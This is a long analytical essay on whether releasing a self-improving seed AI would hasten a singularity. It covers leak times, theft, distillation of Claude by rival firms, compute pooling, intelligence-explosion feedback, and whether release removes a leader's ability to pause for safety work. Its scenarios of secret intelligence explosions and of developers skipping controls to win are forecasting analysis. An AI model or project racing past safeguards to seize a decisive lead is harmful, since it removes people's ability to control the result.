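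### A limit on what publishing can save

The five-lab example left out leaks. To add them, suppose that every idea reaches all five labs within L years of its discovery, and that labs can find the ideas in any order. If the labs share everything, the race ends as soon as one of them finds the last missing idea. In a closed race, that lab may still lack ideas that others have found. But every lab will have all the ideas within L years, so publishing ends the race at most L years sooner.

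The typical saving is smaller. The table uses the same numbers as before (five missing ideas, each lab finding any given idea at a rate of 0.2 per year) and assumes that each secret leaks after exactly the stated time.

| Time for an idea to reach every lab | Median wait in a closed race | Time that sharing saves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years | None |
| 6 months | 2.1 years | Under 1 month |
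| 1 year | 2.3 years | 3 months |
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 11 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 years | 19 months |
| Ideas never leak | 5.5 years | 41 months |

If ideas take a year to leak, sharing saves only about three months, because most of the other ideas are old enough to have leaked by the time someone finds the last one.

The delays add up if each idea depends on the one before it. While an idea is secret, only the lab that found it can look for the next one. Each idea except the last can therefore add a delay of up to L years, the leak time. With five ideas and a leak time of one year, sharing could save up to four years. Self-improvement probably resembles this case more closely, since each version of a seed AI helps to build the next.

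Both limits assume that labs do the same amount of research whether or not the code is published, and that a leak is as useful as a publication. They also count only the racing labs. Outsiders may never hear of a leak, so a release could save more than L if outsiders used the published code to find something the labs had missed.

### Staff who move or talk

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways an AI developer's methods can get out. They drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, who worried most about methods getting out through people. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to explain in a conversation. The experts thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could feasibly learn secrets from a former employee.

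Employees can carry knowledge out of a closed project without taking any files. The OpenAI researchers who left to found Anthropic in 2021 took years of experience in training large models with them, and a confidentiality agreement can't erase that experience.

Information also spreads between companies through gossip. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck describes hearing about one company from friends at another. Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company staff gave similar answers. This is only a rough guide to how long secrets take to leak, because the guess covers information useful for AI safety and Buck is unusually well connected. Buck also thinks technical methods have been the least important part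 of what insiders know.

### Stolen files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He was also founding an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

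A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August a judge threw out the espionage charges but upheld the rest, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case suggests that a thief can take a lot of material from a large company without much skill. It offers little evidence of how much research time such documents would save a rival.

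A rival that steals a model's weights gets a working system at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods are more valuable than weights, because a rival can use them in every model it trains afterwards. This is only true if the rival has enough chips, data and engineers.

In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that key AI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He thought the government could learn them at San Francisco parties, without elaborate spying. That period has passed, but the prediction is hard to check because anyone who obtained the secrets would have good reason to hide it.

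### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its code or weights or hiring its developers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. If the agencies are right, some of Fable 5's ability reached a rival in about five weeks. But the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*,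 2026).

*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) notes that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, is limited by what the teacher model can do. A follower can use it to get close to the leader but needs another method to overtake.

A model by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats all leaks this way. Each month the follower advances by

own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

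so leaks close about 11% of the gap each month. For a follower six months behind, they supply 81% of its progress at first. That help fades as the gap narrows, so if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to draw level. Gan fitted these numbers to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't measurements. The leader's own speed doesn't depend on the follower in this model, so more leakage would bring the follower closer without changing the date at which the leader finishes.

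### Rivals who find the same thing

In March 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew about them, from their own research or from gossip. So publication probably saved those two companies very little time, though it helped everyone else.

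A secret can also lose its value before anyone rediscovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, if a secret halves a lab's computing needs, a rival that never learns it could make up the difference with other improvements in about eight months.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) presents evidence that some developers have valuable proprietary techniques, but that these matter less at the frontier, where scale counts for more, than in building smaller models that perform well for their size. If that is right, much of a leading company's advantage is in its chips, which rivals couldn't get from a leak or a code release.

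### How soon others reproduced o1

The best-documented case of a leading lab losing a secret is the reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1. Buck dates the project, then known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest. OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, so it kept the advance from the public for about ten months. Buck has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method.

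OpenAI didn't publish the method behind o1, but the launch showed that it worked. The company said the main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *Scaling of Search and Learning* used that statement as the starting point for a plan to reproduce o1.

Other researchers were already trying to replicate o1. *O1 Replication Journey*, a progress report from October 2024, describes a team studying OpenAI's public examples of o1's reasoning. The team also used a dataset OpenAI had released, with a score for each step of a solution. In December, *o1-Coder* (2024) described several replication efforts at universities and companies.

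DeepSeek released R1, the first strong open copy of o1-preview, in January 2025. The leak time was therefore four months counting from o1-preview's launch, or about 14 months counting from the first sign of Q*. Closed rivals may have worked out the method sooner without announcing it.

Distillation may have helped DeepSeek, as the NSA, CISA and FBI allege. But most of the models they list as sources came out after January 2025, so DeepSeek can't have used those models to build the first version of R1.

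Many more groups succeeded once DeepSeek published its method. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (April 2025) lists several of these projects. A group at Berkeley reproduced some of the behaviour cheaply. Another team trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 maths problems, and it beat o1-preview on a set of competition questions.

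A well-staffed lab needed about four months and a few hints, while smaller groups mostly waited for a published recipe. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) offers an explanation. People who can see the best existing solution can improve it in small steps, but people who can't see it have to make a larger advance at once. A lab that knows something is possible knows what to aim for, but it still needs the staff and chips to get there.

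### What it costs to keep a secret longer

A company can lengthen its leak time only by restricting its own researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security and illustrate them with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen. She chooses training data and wants to know how it affects another team's secret training recipe.

At the lowest security level, a researcher who wants another team's recipe can open that team's files and read it. At the highest, she doesn't know who works on it and has to send her request through an administrative office. Two researchers then prepare a summary without the secret details, a security officer reviews it, and staff give her the summary on a removable drive. At this level, no one may work remotely on secret methods, and anyone who changes teams must go through a cooling-off period.

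This recreates the problem of the five secretive labs inside a single company, where some people lack ideas that their colleagues have already found. A closed race with very good security could therefore be slow because rivals duplicate each other's work and teams within each company do too, whereas publishing would remove both kinds of duplication.

### Whom secrecy delays most

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long outsiders wait for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. Each group of outsiders gets a substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt) and its mean wait is 1/λ. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, λ is the sum of their rates.

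Suppose a rival would need an average of five years to steal a method, two years to copy it by distillation and four years to work it out alone. The rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25 per year, which add up to 0.95, so the first success would take 1.05 years on average. If perfect security ruled out theft, the total rate would fall to 0.75 and the average wait would rise to only 1.33 years.

Commey's baseline uses the same total, 0.95, for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for distributed defenders, the many separate people and organisations that protect software. Both rates are illustrative assumptions. The last column of the table gives the average delay if the developer withholds the model for two years and then publishes it.

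| Group | Mean wait for a substitute | Still waiting after one year | Average delay from two years' withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% | 0.9 years |
| Distributed defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 1.1 years |
| People with no other route | Unlimited | 100% | 2 years |

Withholding the code causes the longest delay for people who have no other way to get a substitute, because everyone else might get one before the two years are up. Releasing it therefore adds the most to what those people can do.

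Releasing the code doesn't necessarily change the date of a singularity. The leading project already has the model, so it doesn't need to wait for a release. The people whom secrecy delays most also tend to lack research staff and chips, and Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips just to run Kimi K3. They would affect the date only if they discovered something that a leading project could use.

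Commey built the model to weigh misuse against the benefits of access, and it does not include a research race. Its treatment of leak routes is still useful for a race, but it needs one adjustment because the limit L in the five-lab example is the time until the last lab has an idea, which can be much longer than the average wait. If four rivals each had a rate of 0.95 and their waits were independent, the first would get a secret after about three months on average and the last after about 2.2 years.

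In practice, labs' waits for a method aren't independent, as Commey acknowledges. When DeepSeek published R1, every lab that still lacked its method got it on the same day. One rival can therefore reveal a secret to the whole field by publishing it, even if the company that first discovered it never does.

### Why secrets may last longer near the end

Competition currently pushes companies to launch new models soon after training them. Buck expects this to change if one company pulls far ahead because its AI is speeding up its own research. Such a company would be free to keep its best model for internal use, and outsiders would hear less about it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the company might also want secrecy because it fears that its government would take it over.

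If the company didn't launch the model, rivals couldn't distil it and might not know what was possible. In the example with three leak routes, removing distillation alone would raise a rival's mean wait from 1.05 to 2.2 years. Leak times from 2024 and 2025 may therefore underestimate those in the last stage of a closed race. However, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also considers the objection that a company might need customer interactions to train powerful models, in which case it couldn't keep them entirely to itself.

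## What happens if a working self-improving AI is released

If a project publishes the code, weights and training method of a seed AI that can do AI research well enough to improve itself, the project has probably already been running the system for weeks or months on chips it controls. The release changes the date of a singularity only if outsiders add their computing power to a common effort, contribute better ideas than the project has, or take fewer precautions than it does.

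### From the first day to the first outside improvement

On the first day, people all over the world copy the files, but most lack the computing power to do much with them.

Over the next few weeks, the recipients that matter are rival labs, cloud companies and governments with large computing clusters. Each compares the released system with the best one it already has. A lab nearly as advanced as the maker gains little, while a lab six months behind may switch to the new system at once.

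A lab that adopted a released seed AI could probably reassign chips to it within about a week, but it would have to take them from its own projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that after the company restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, the chips assigned to reinforcement-learning work on Astra fell by 59% within a week. Increased use by other models made up about 85% of the drop.

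After release, outsiders' copies start from the same place as the maker's copies did. They have the same training, so they are likely to try many of the same things first, which the maker may have tried weeks earlier. An outside improvement helps only if the maker hasn't already found it. The outsider who finds it must also share it or use it to overtake the maker.

If the improvement requires training a new model from scratch, outsiders may need months to produce the next generation. The maker could be a generation ahead by then.

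### What the rest of the world's chips could add

Suppose the maker has a quarter of the world's research compute and, working alone, would reach superintelligence in 12 months. Suppose also that research speed again grows with the square root of resources, so that four times the resources give twice the speed.

If everyone joins one effort, superintelligence arrives after six months. If every recipient works alone with less computing power than the maker, the maker still finishes first, after 12 months, as it would have without publishing the code.

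| What happens after release | Share of research compute in the fastest effort | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 25% | 12 months |
| A tenth of the outsiders' chips join the maker | 32.5% | 10.5 months |
| Half of the outsiders' chips join the maker | 62.5% | 7.6 months |
| All outsiders join forces without the maker | 75% | 6.9 months |
| Everyone joins one effort | 100% | 6 months |

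The first contributors matter most. A tenth of the outsiders' chips provides about a quarter of the total saving, so a release could matter even if most recipients never cooperated.

The biggest owners of chips have the least reason to pool them. A rival lab that wants to win can take the released system and keep its own improvements secret. Universities and volunteers might share more willingly, but they have far fewer chips. Chips in different places exchange data more slowly than chips in the same building, so a scattered pool is better suited to many small experiments than to one large training run.

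A single outsider could still beat the maker by devoting a larger share of its chips to self-improvement. Suppose the maker's 12-month estimate assumes that it spends half its research compute on safety tests and other projects, leaving 12.5% of the world total for self-improvement. A rival with 15% that skips the tests and drops everything else would finish in about 11 months, so cutting precautions moves the date by only a month in this example.

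Release brings the date forward much more if the maker isn't the biggest owner of chips. If a lab with 10% of research compute publishes its system and a rival with 25% adopts it, the rival needs about 7.6 months where the maker would have needed 12, even if nobody cooperates.

The effect of better ideas is harder to include in the table. If one outsider already has the last idea the maker needs, publishing the code could end the race almost immediately, no matter how the chips are divided.

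### How strongly AI research feeds on itself

The 12 months were an assumption. How long the climb takes depends mostly on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

Suppose AIs doing AI research double the efficiency of their own software. The same chips can then run twice as many equally capable copies, so the project has twice as many researchers looking for the next doubling. But the easy improvements come first, so the next doubling takes more research than the last.

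Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, compare these two effects using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, twice as much research makes the software four times as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, even without more chips, and more time if r is below 1.

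With the square-root rule from the last example, each doubling takes

2^((1/r − 1)/2)

times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes the maker three months and that ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, are enough for superintelligence. The last column gives the time saved if outsiders need six months to get organised and then all join the maker.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Maker's time for ten doublings | Time saved by a common effort |
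|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 116% | 5.3 years | 29 months |
| 1 | 100% | 2.5 years | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 94% | 2.0 years | 9 months |
| 3.6 | 78% | 1.0 year | 3 months |

In this simple model, quadrupling the resources halves the remaining wait for any value of r. A release therefore saves the most time when self-improvement is slow, because the remaining wait is longer. When r is high, the maker may be most of the way to a singularity before anyone else has organised a contribution.

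Davidson and Houlden think r could be from about 0.4 to 3.6 once AI has automated AI research, with 1.2 in the middle. Outcomes differ greatly across that range. At 0.4, ten doublings on a fixed stock of chips would take about 66 years, so in practice the date would depend on how fast the world built more chips.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also conclude from past progress in algorithms that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's loop, in which people still do much of the work, is too weak for this. Their estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Eth and Davidson's conclusion, which is about a loop in which AI does all the work.

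Software can't improve forever, and nobody knows how much further it can go. One author of the paper about r granted, in reply to comments, that this uncertainty was much larger than their simulations had allowed, and that very dramatic explosions should get more weight. The limit could also be low. If the maker's software stopped improving just short of superintelligence, more chips might be the only way to get further, and a release that attracted them could produce superintelligence without the wait for new data centres.

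### Whether scarce chips would stop the process

The main objection to a high r is that more AI researchers can't replace chips. The researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use the same scarce computing power that they run on. Doubling the number of copies doesn't help much if they all have to wait for the same cluster.

Eth and Davidson consider two versions of this objection: that training a new system from scratch takes months, and that better algorithms often require expensive experiments. They think both would slow progress but find workarounds that could still allow a runaway loop. For instance, a project might use a gain in efficiency to make its next training run shorter rather than larger, or learn from small experiments what it used to learn from big ones.

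The effect of a release depends heavily on which side of this dispute is right. Suppose an improvement takes six months of thinking and writing code, followed by six months of experiments. An AI that did the first part instantly would only double the speed, and further gains in thinking speed would not help. If the common effort then had four times as many chips as the maker and could run the experiments side by side, it could cut them to six weeks. It would finish four times as fast as the maker, double the gain that the square-root rule predicts.

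But extra clusters would mostly sit idle if each experiment depends on the result of the last, or if the bottleneck is a single training run that has to happen on one tightly connected cluster. So a shortage of chips makes outsiders' hardware more valuable for research that can be split across separate clusters, but that hardware is nearly useless for the rest.

The evidence doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. They were using AI agents more, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power over that period. The company calls compute "another gating factor" and thinks compute may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

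Self-improvement could eventually go beyond software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe further feedback loops in which AI improves chip technology and, in the "full-stack" version, every part of the process that produces AI. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries.

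The full-stack case depends more on outside companies, because no AI lab owns the factories. But the maker could let chip companies use the system over the internet without publishing anything. A release would then add only what those companies could do with their own copy of the weights, such as training the system on designs they wouldn't send to anyone else.

### Who has the chips

The one-quarter share in the example is only a guess, because companies don't usually say how much computing power they use for research. But their spending suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic have far more computing power than Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu.

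The distribution of compute would limit a common effort to improve the released system. The companies with the most research compute are largely the ones that already have frontier systems, so they would learn the least from the release, and they are also racing each other. The developers that would learn the most don't have enough chips to run the system.

American export controls are meant to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. In November 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. Chips still get past the controls, though. Some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which the US hadn't approved for export to China, turned up in at least two data centres linked to Megaspeed, a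 company the US has blacklisted.

Publishing a seed AI would leave these controls in place, but a Chinese lab that could run the best system in the world would get more research out of every chip it had, smuggled or not. The lab would still need more effective computing power than the system's maker, or an idea the maker lacked, to bring the singularity forward on its own.

### How much AI research AI does already

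How soon anyone could release a working self-improving AI depends on how much research today's systems can do alone. Some of the best figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In October, OpenAI's agents, working without human intervention, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

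Part of the increase could come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The averages also combine tasks with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A seed AI would have to do both kinds of work.

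Using these agents takes a lot of computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. At that rate, a university group of ten would need $24,000 a day. Free weights would save the group the developer's margin, but it would still have to pay for the chips.

For now, people supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge.

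The effect of a release depends on its timing. While human ideas still drive progress, publication brings in thousands of people who think differently from the maker's staff. Once the AI comes up with most of the ideas, outsiders are running copies of it and mainly add more chips.

The best evidence that the loop is already speeding up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, its staff estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the increase. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

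The number warrants caution. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers also may not carry over to research without clear answers.

Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company describes the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So at least one leading developer believes its rivals would go faster if they had access to what it knows. Unlike outsiders, Anthropic has seen the information, but it could still be wrong, and faster rivals wouldn't necessarily bring the singularity sooner.

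The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts after reading METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI assistance alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. All of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also mention a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements are enough to sustain the explosion.

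If the climb takes a year, a perfect common effort could save at most six months in the quarter-share example. If outsiders need six months to get organised, it could save at most three. The saving could shrink further if others steal the system first. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher developed in the near future, and perhaps the weights.

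Their figures also show roughly what a follower would gain from a release today. One version of their forecast assumes that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. A lab six months behind that received the leader's system would go from the first figure to the second, so its research would run about 40% faster and it would catch up sooner. With fewer chips, though, it would still be slower than the leader.

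### Would AIs that share outgrow one that doesn't?

The quarter-share example assumes that separate projects could combine their improvements if they wanted to. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about that in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). By then Yudkowsky had moved far from the open "Planetary AI Pool" of his 2000 plan. The two disagreed about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left everybody else behind.

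Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its tools are good for improving each other, and it keeps the improvements to itself, planning to emerge only when it can take over most industries. The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

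Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed a few big ideas. Besides big ideas, most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use those tools.

In a post called "Shared AI Wins", Hanson argued that an AI that exchanges parts with others should outgrow one that develops in secret. In his view, a new technology starts out in many incompatible forms, then people settle on a few standards and compete over smaller variations. Groups with common standards can share their improvements, so they accumulate more than a group working alone can.

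Yudkowsky thought AIs would have great difficulty exchanging anything. Two AIs that learn about apples separately would each form their own concept of an apple, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Developers would usually find it easier to let a new system relearn everything than to import what another has learned. Yudkowsky therefore expected one project to get far ahead of the others, mostly by its own efforts. Hanson's summary was that the project might go from unnoticed to unstoppable in a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a week sounds short only to a human, since a fast processor could do 10^15 sequential operations in that time.

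He also doubted that numbers could make up for speed or quality. He wrote that ten thousand researchers working for a year can't do the work of a hundred researchers over a hundred years. The square-root rule supports this, since the ten thousand would go only ten times as fast as the hundred and would do a tenth of the work in their one year.

Hanson traced the disagreement to the relative importance of "architecture", a system's most important and least modular features, and "content", its many small, modular ones. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, developers with a common architecture can trade it, and the whole sector grows together. If a few deep insights into architecture matter most, whoever has them can get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson didn't see enough such insights for that. Even twenty of them, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply its power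 by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough.

Later events have supported each of them on different points. Developers did settle on a common architecture, the transformer, and a trick that improves one model often improves another. Hanson was also right that AI would need an enormous amount of content. But he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and modern models are built in a very similar way. He had more hope for Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand.

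Yudkowsky was largely right that learned parts are hard to trade between AIs. A developer can't take the part of Claude that handles chemistry and plug it into GPT. Developers usually train a major new model from scratch, even when they have an older one with most of the same knowledge. They transfer knowledge between models mostly through text, as in distillation, which works even when the models' internal representations differ.

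Researchers can combine two networks by averaging their weights, and the result often has abilities from both. This generally works only if the two networks began as copies of the same trained network and haven't drifted too far apart. Models from rival labs don't meet that condition, but everyone who downloaded a released seed AI would start with identical weights. If one group trained its copy to design better experiments and another trained its copy to write faster code, a third could try merging the two.

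So publication would create much of the compatibility that Hanson's argument requires and that Yudkowsky thought was missing. That compatibility might not last long, because the first group to train a new generation from scratch, perhaps with a different design, could no longer merge its weights with everyone else's. The group could still share code, data and written results, as researchers do now.

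No single project has pulled away from the others yet. But the speedup that METR measured came from a company that used its own AI to improve its own research and hid the details. In that respect the leading labs now resemble UberTool, although they also sell their products and buy their chips from others.

Hanson thought that leaks and common standards, among other things, make competitors more alike, and that this would make the outcome safer. But he noted that someone who cared mainly about how well the winner performed should want competitors to differ more. Since the winner sets the date of a singularity, this is another reason to worry that a release could narrow the search, as sharing did in the programming contest.

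If Hanson is right about how AI improves, a release could still bring a singularity much sooner, because a large community sharing its work would find small improvements that no single lab had time for. Yudkowsky's timescale would leave hardly any time for that. If self-improvement took six weeks and outsiders needed four of them to start contributing, their help would save only a week even if it doubled the speed from then on.

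## Whether release takes away the ability to slow down on purpose

In most of the examples so far, the leading project moved as fast as it could, but it might instead pause just short of superintelligence to make sure it can control the result. Bostrom argues that a project can pause without being overtaken only while it is well ahead of its rivals. If releasing a seed AI's code eliminates that lead, it also rules out the pause, and a singularity comes sooner even if nobody's research speeds up.

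### How a lead buys time for safety work

Some safety work may have to wait until the AI is nearly finished, because how to control a system can depend on how it works. Bostrom supposes that designing, installing and testing the controls takes six months after everything else works. In a close race, a team that spent those six months could lose its lead to a less careful one. The more teams near the front, the more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

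Suppose the leader could reach superintelligence in 12 months, or in 18 with the safety work, and its closest rival is eight months behind and wouldn't pause. The leader can do the safety work and still finish first, after 18 months. If a release cuts its lead to two months, the rival will finish after 14 months, while the leader is still testing. The leader can predict this, so it may skip the safety work and finish after 12 months. The release therefore brings the singularity forward by four to six months.

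Safeguards that slow the AI itself have a similar effect. If they cut its rate of self-improvement to two-thirds of normal, the 12 months would again become 18. Bostrom thinks the leader might have to accept such a handicap only until it found a better method of control. In the meantime, the leader might get other countries to agree to stop anyone from launching a faster but less safe system. Such an agreement could extend the delay well beyond the original lead.

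A leader can also pause for longer than its lead before followers catch up, because they no longer have its new work to copy. In Gan's model of leaks, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. If the leader had published its code, a follower with enough chips could catch up almost at once.

Losing the ability to pause affects the date only if a closed leader would have used it. If there is a 30% chance that the leader would have paused for six months, a release that made the pause impossible would bring the expected date forward by 1.8 months. The effect is smaller if leaks have already shortened the lead.

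### Would a company use its lead to pause?

Anthropic is a useful test because it once promised to pause and has since made the promise conditional. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

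The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It also thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. For instance, the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

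Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in early December, argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore recommends strict precautions for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them alone.

Anthropic still promises to pause in a situation much like Bostrom's. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has "a significant lead".

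If someone published a seed AI that good, competitors would have it too, and Anthropic's promise would lapse. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them can show that they have contained the risk, but that condition could hardly be met once anyone could download such a system.

Secrecy can also keep the promise from being carried out. Anthropic needs evidence that it is ahead, which is hard to get when rivals hide their work. The company admits that it will often have too little information to tell, so a closed leader could have a six-month lead and never use it to slow down. Labs could reveal what their systems can do without revealing how they work. But in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing each other's capabilities sometimes makes teams less careful.

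The AI commentator Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees out of the teams that build its models. Investors didn't seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

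Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That alone wouldn't change the date of a singularity, because Anthropic's staff can still use the models for research. Postponing a training run does slow research and could change the date, unless the company makes up the time later.

Six weeks is also much less than the delay that Anthropic's chief executive thinks would be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His proposal depends on companies in democratic countries agreeing on limits rather than on Anthropic slowing down alone. They would need government support because some forms of coordination face legal obstacles, and their governments would then try to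 reach an agreement with China.

Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made that September. But a careful company may also want to stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the leading company can do more to pull others towards good safety practices, though he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

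The leader of a closed race would probably pause for weeks on its own, and for much longer only if its rivals paused too. Releasing the code threatens the longer, joint pause most, because every new developer near the frontier would also have to agree to it.

### Is open development safer than secret competition?

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in a 2016 email quoted by Willison (2024) that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. If AI suddenly improves very fast, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, he argued, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" build the unsafe one. He still thought OpenAI should share its science at first, partly to attract researchers.

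This argument is mainly about safety, but a developer who skips the hard part also finishes sooner. The person in Sutskever's example would need a great many chips as well as the code, and most organisations with that many chips already have frontier systems.

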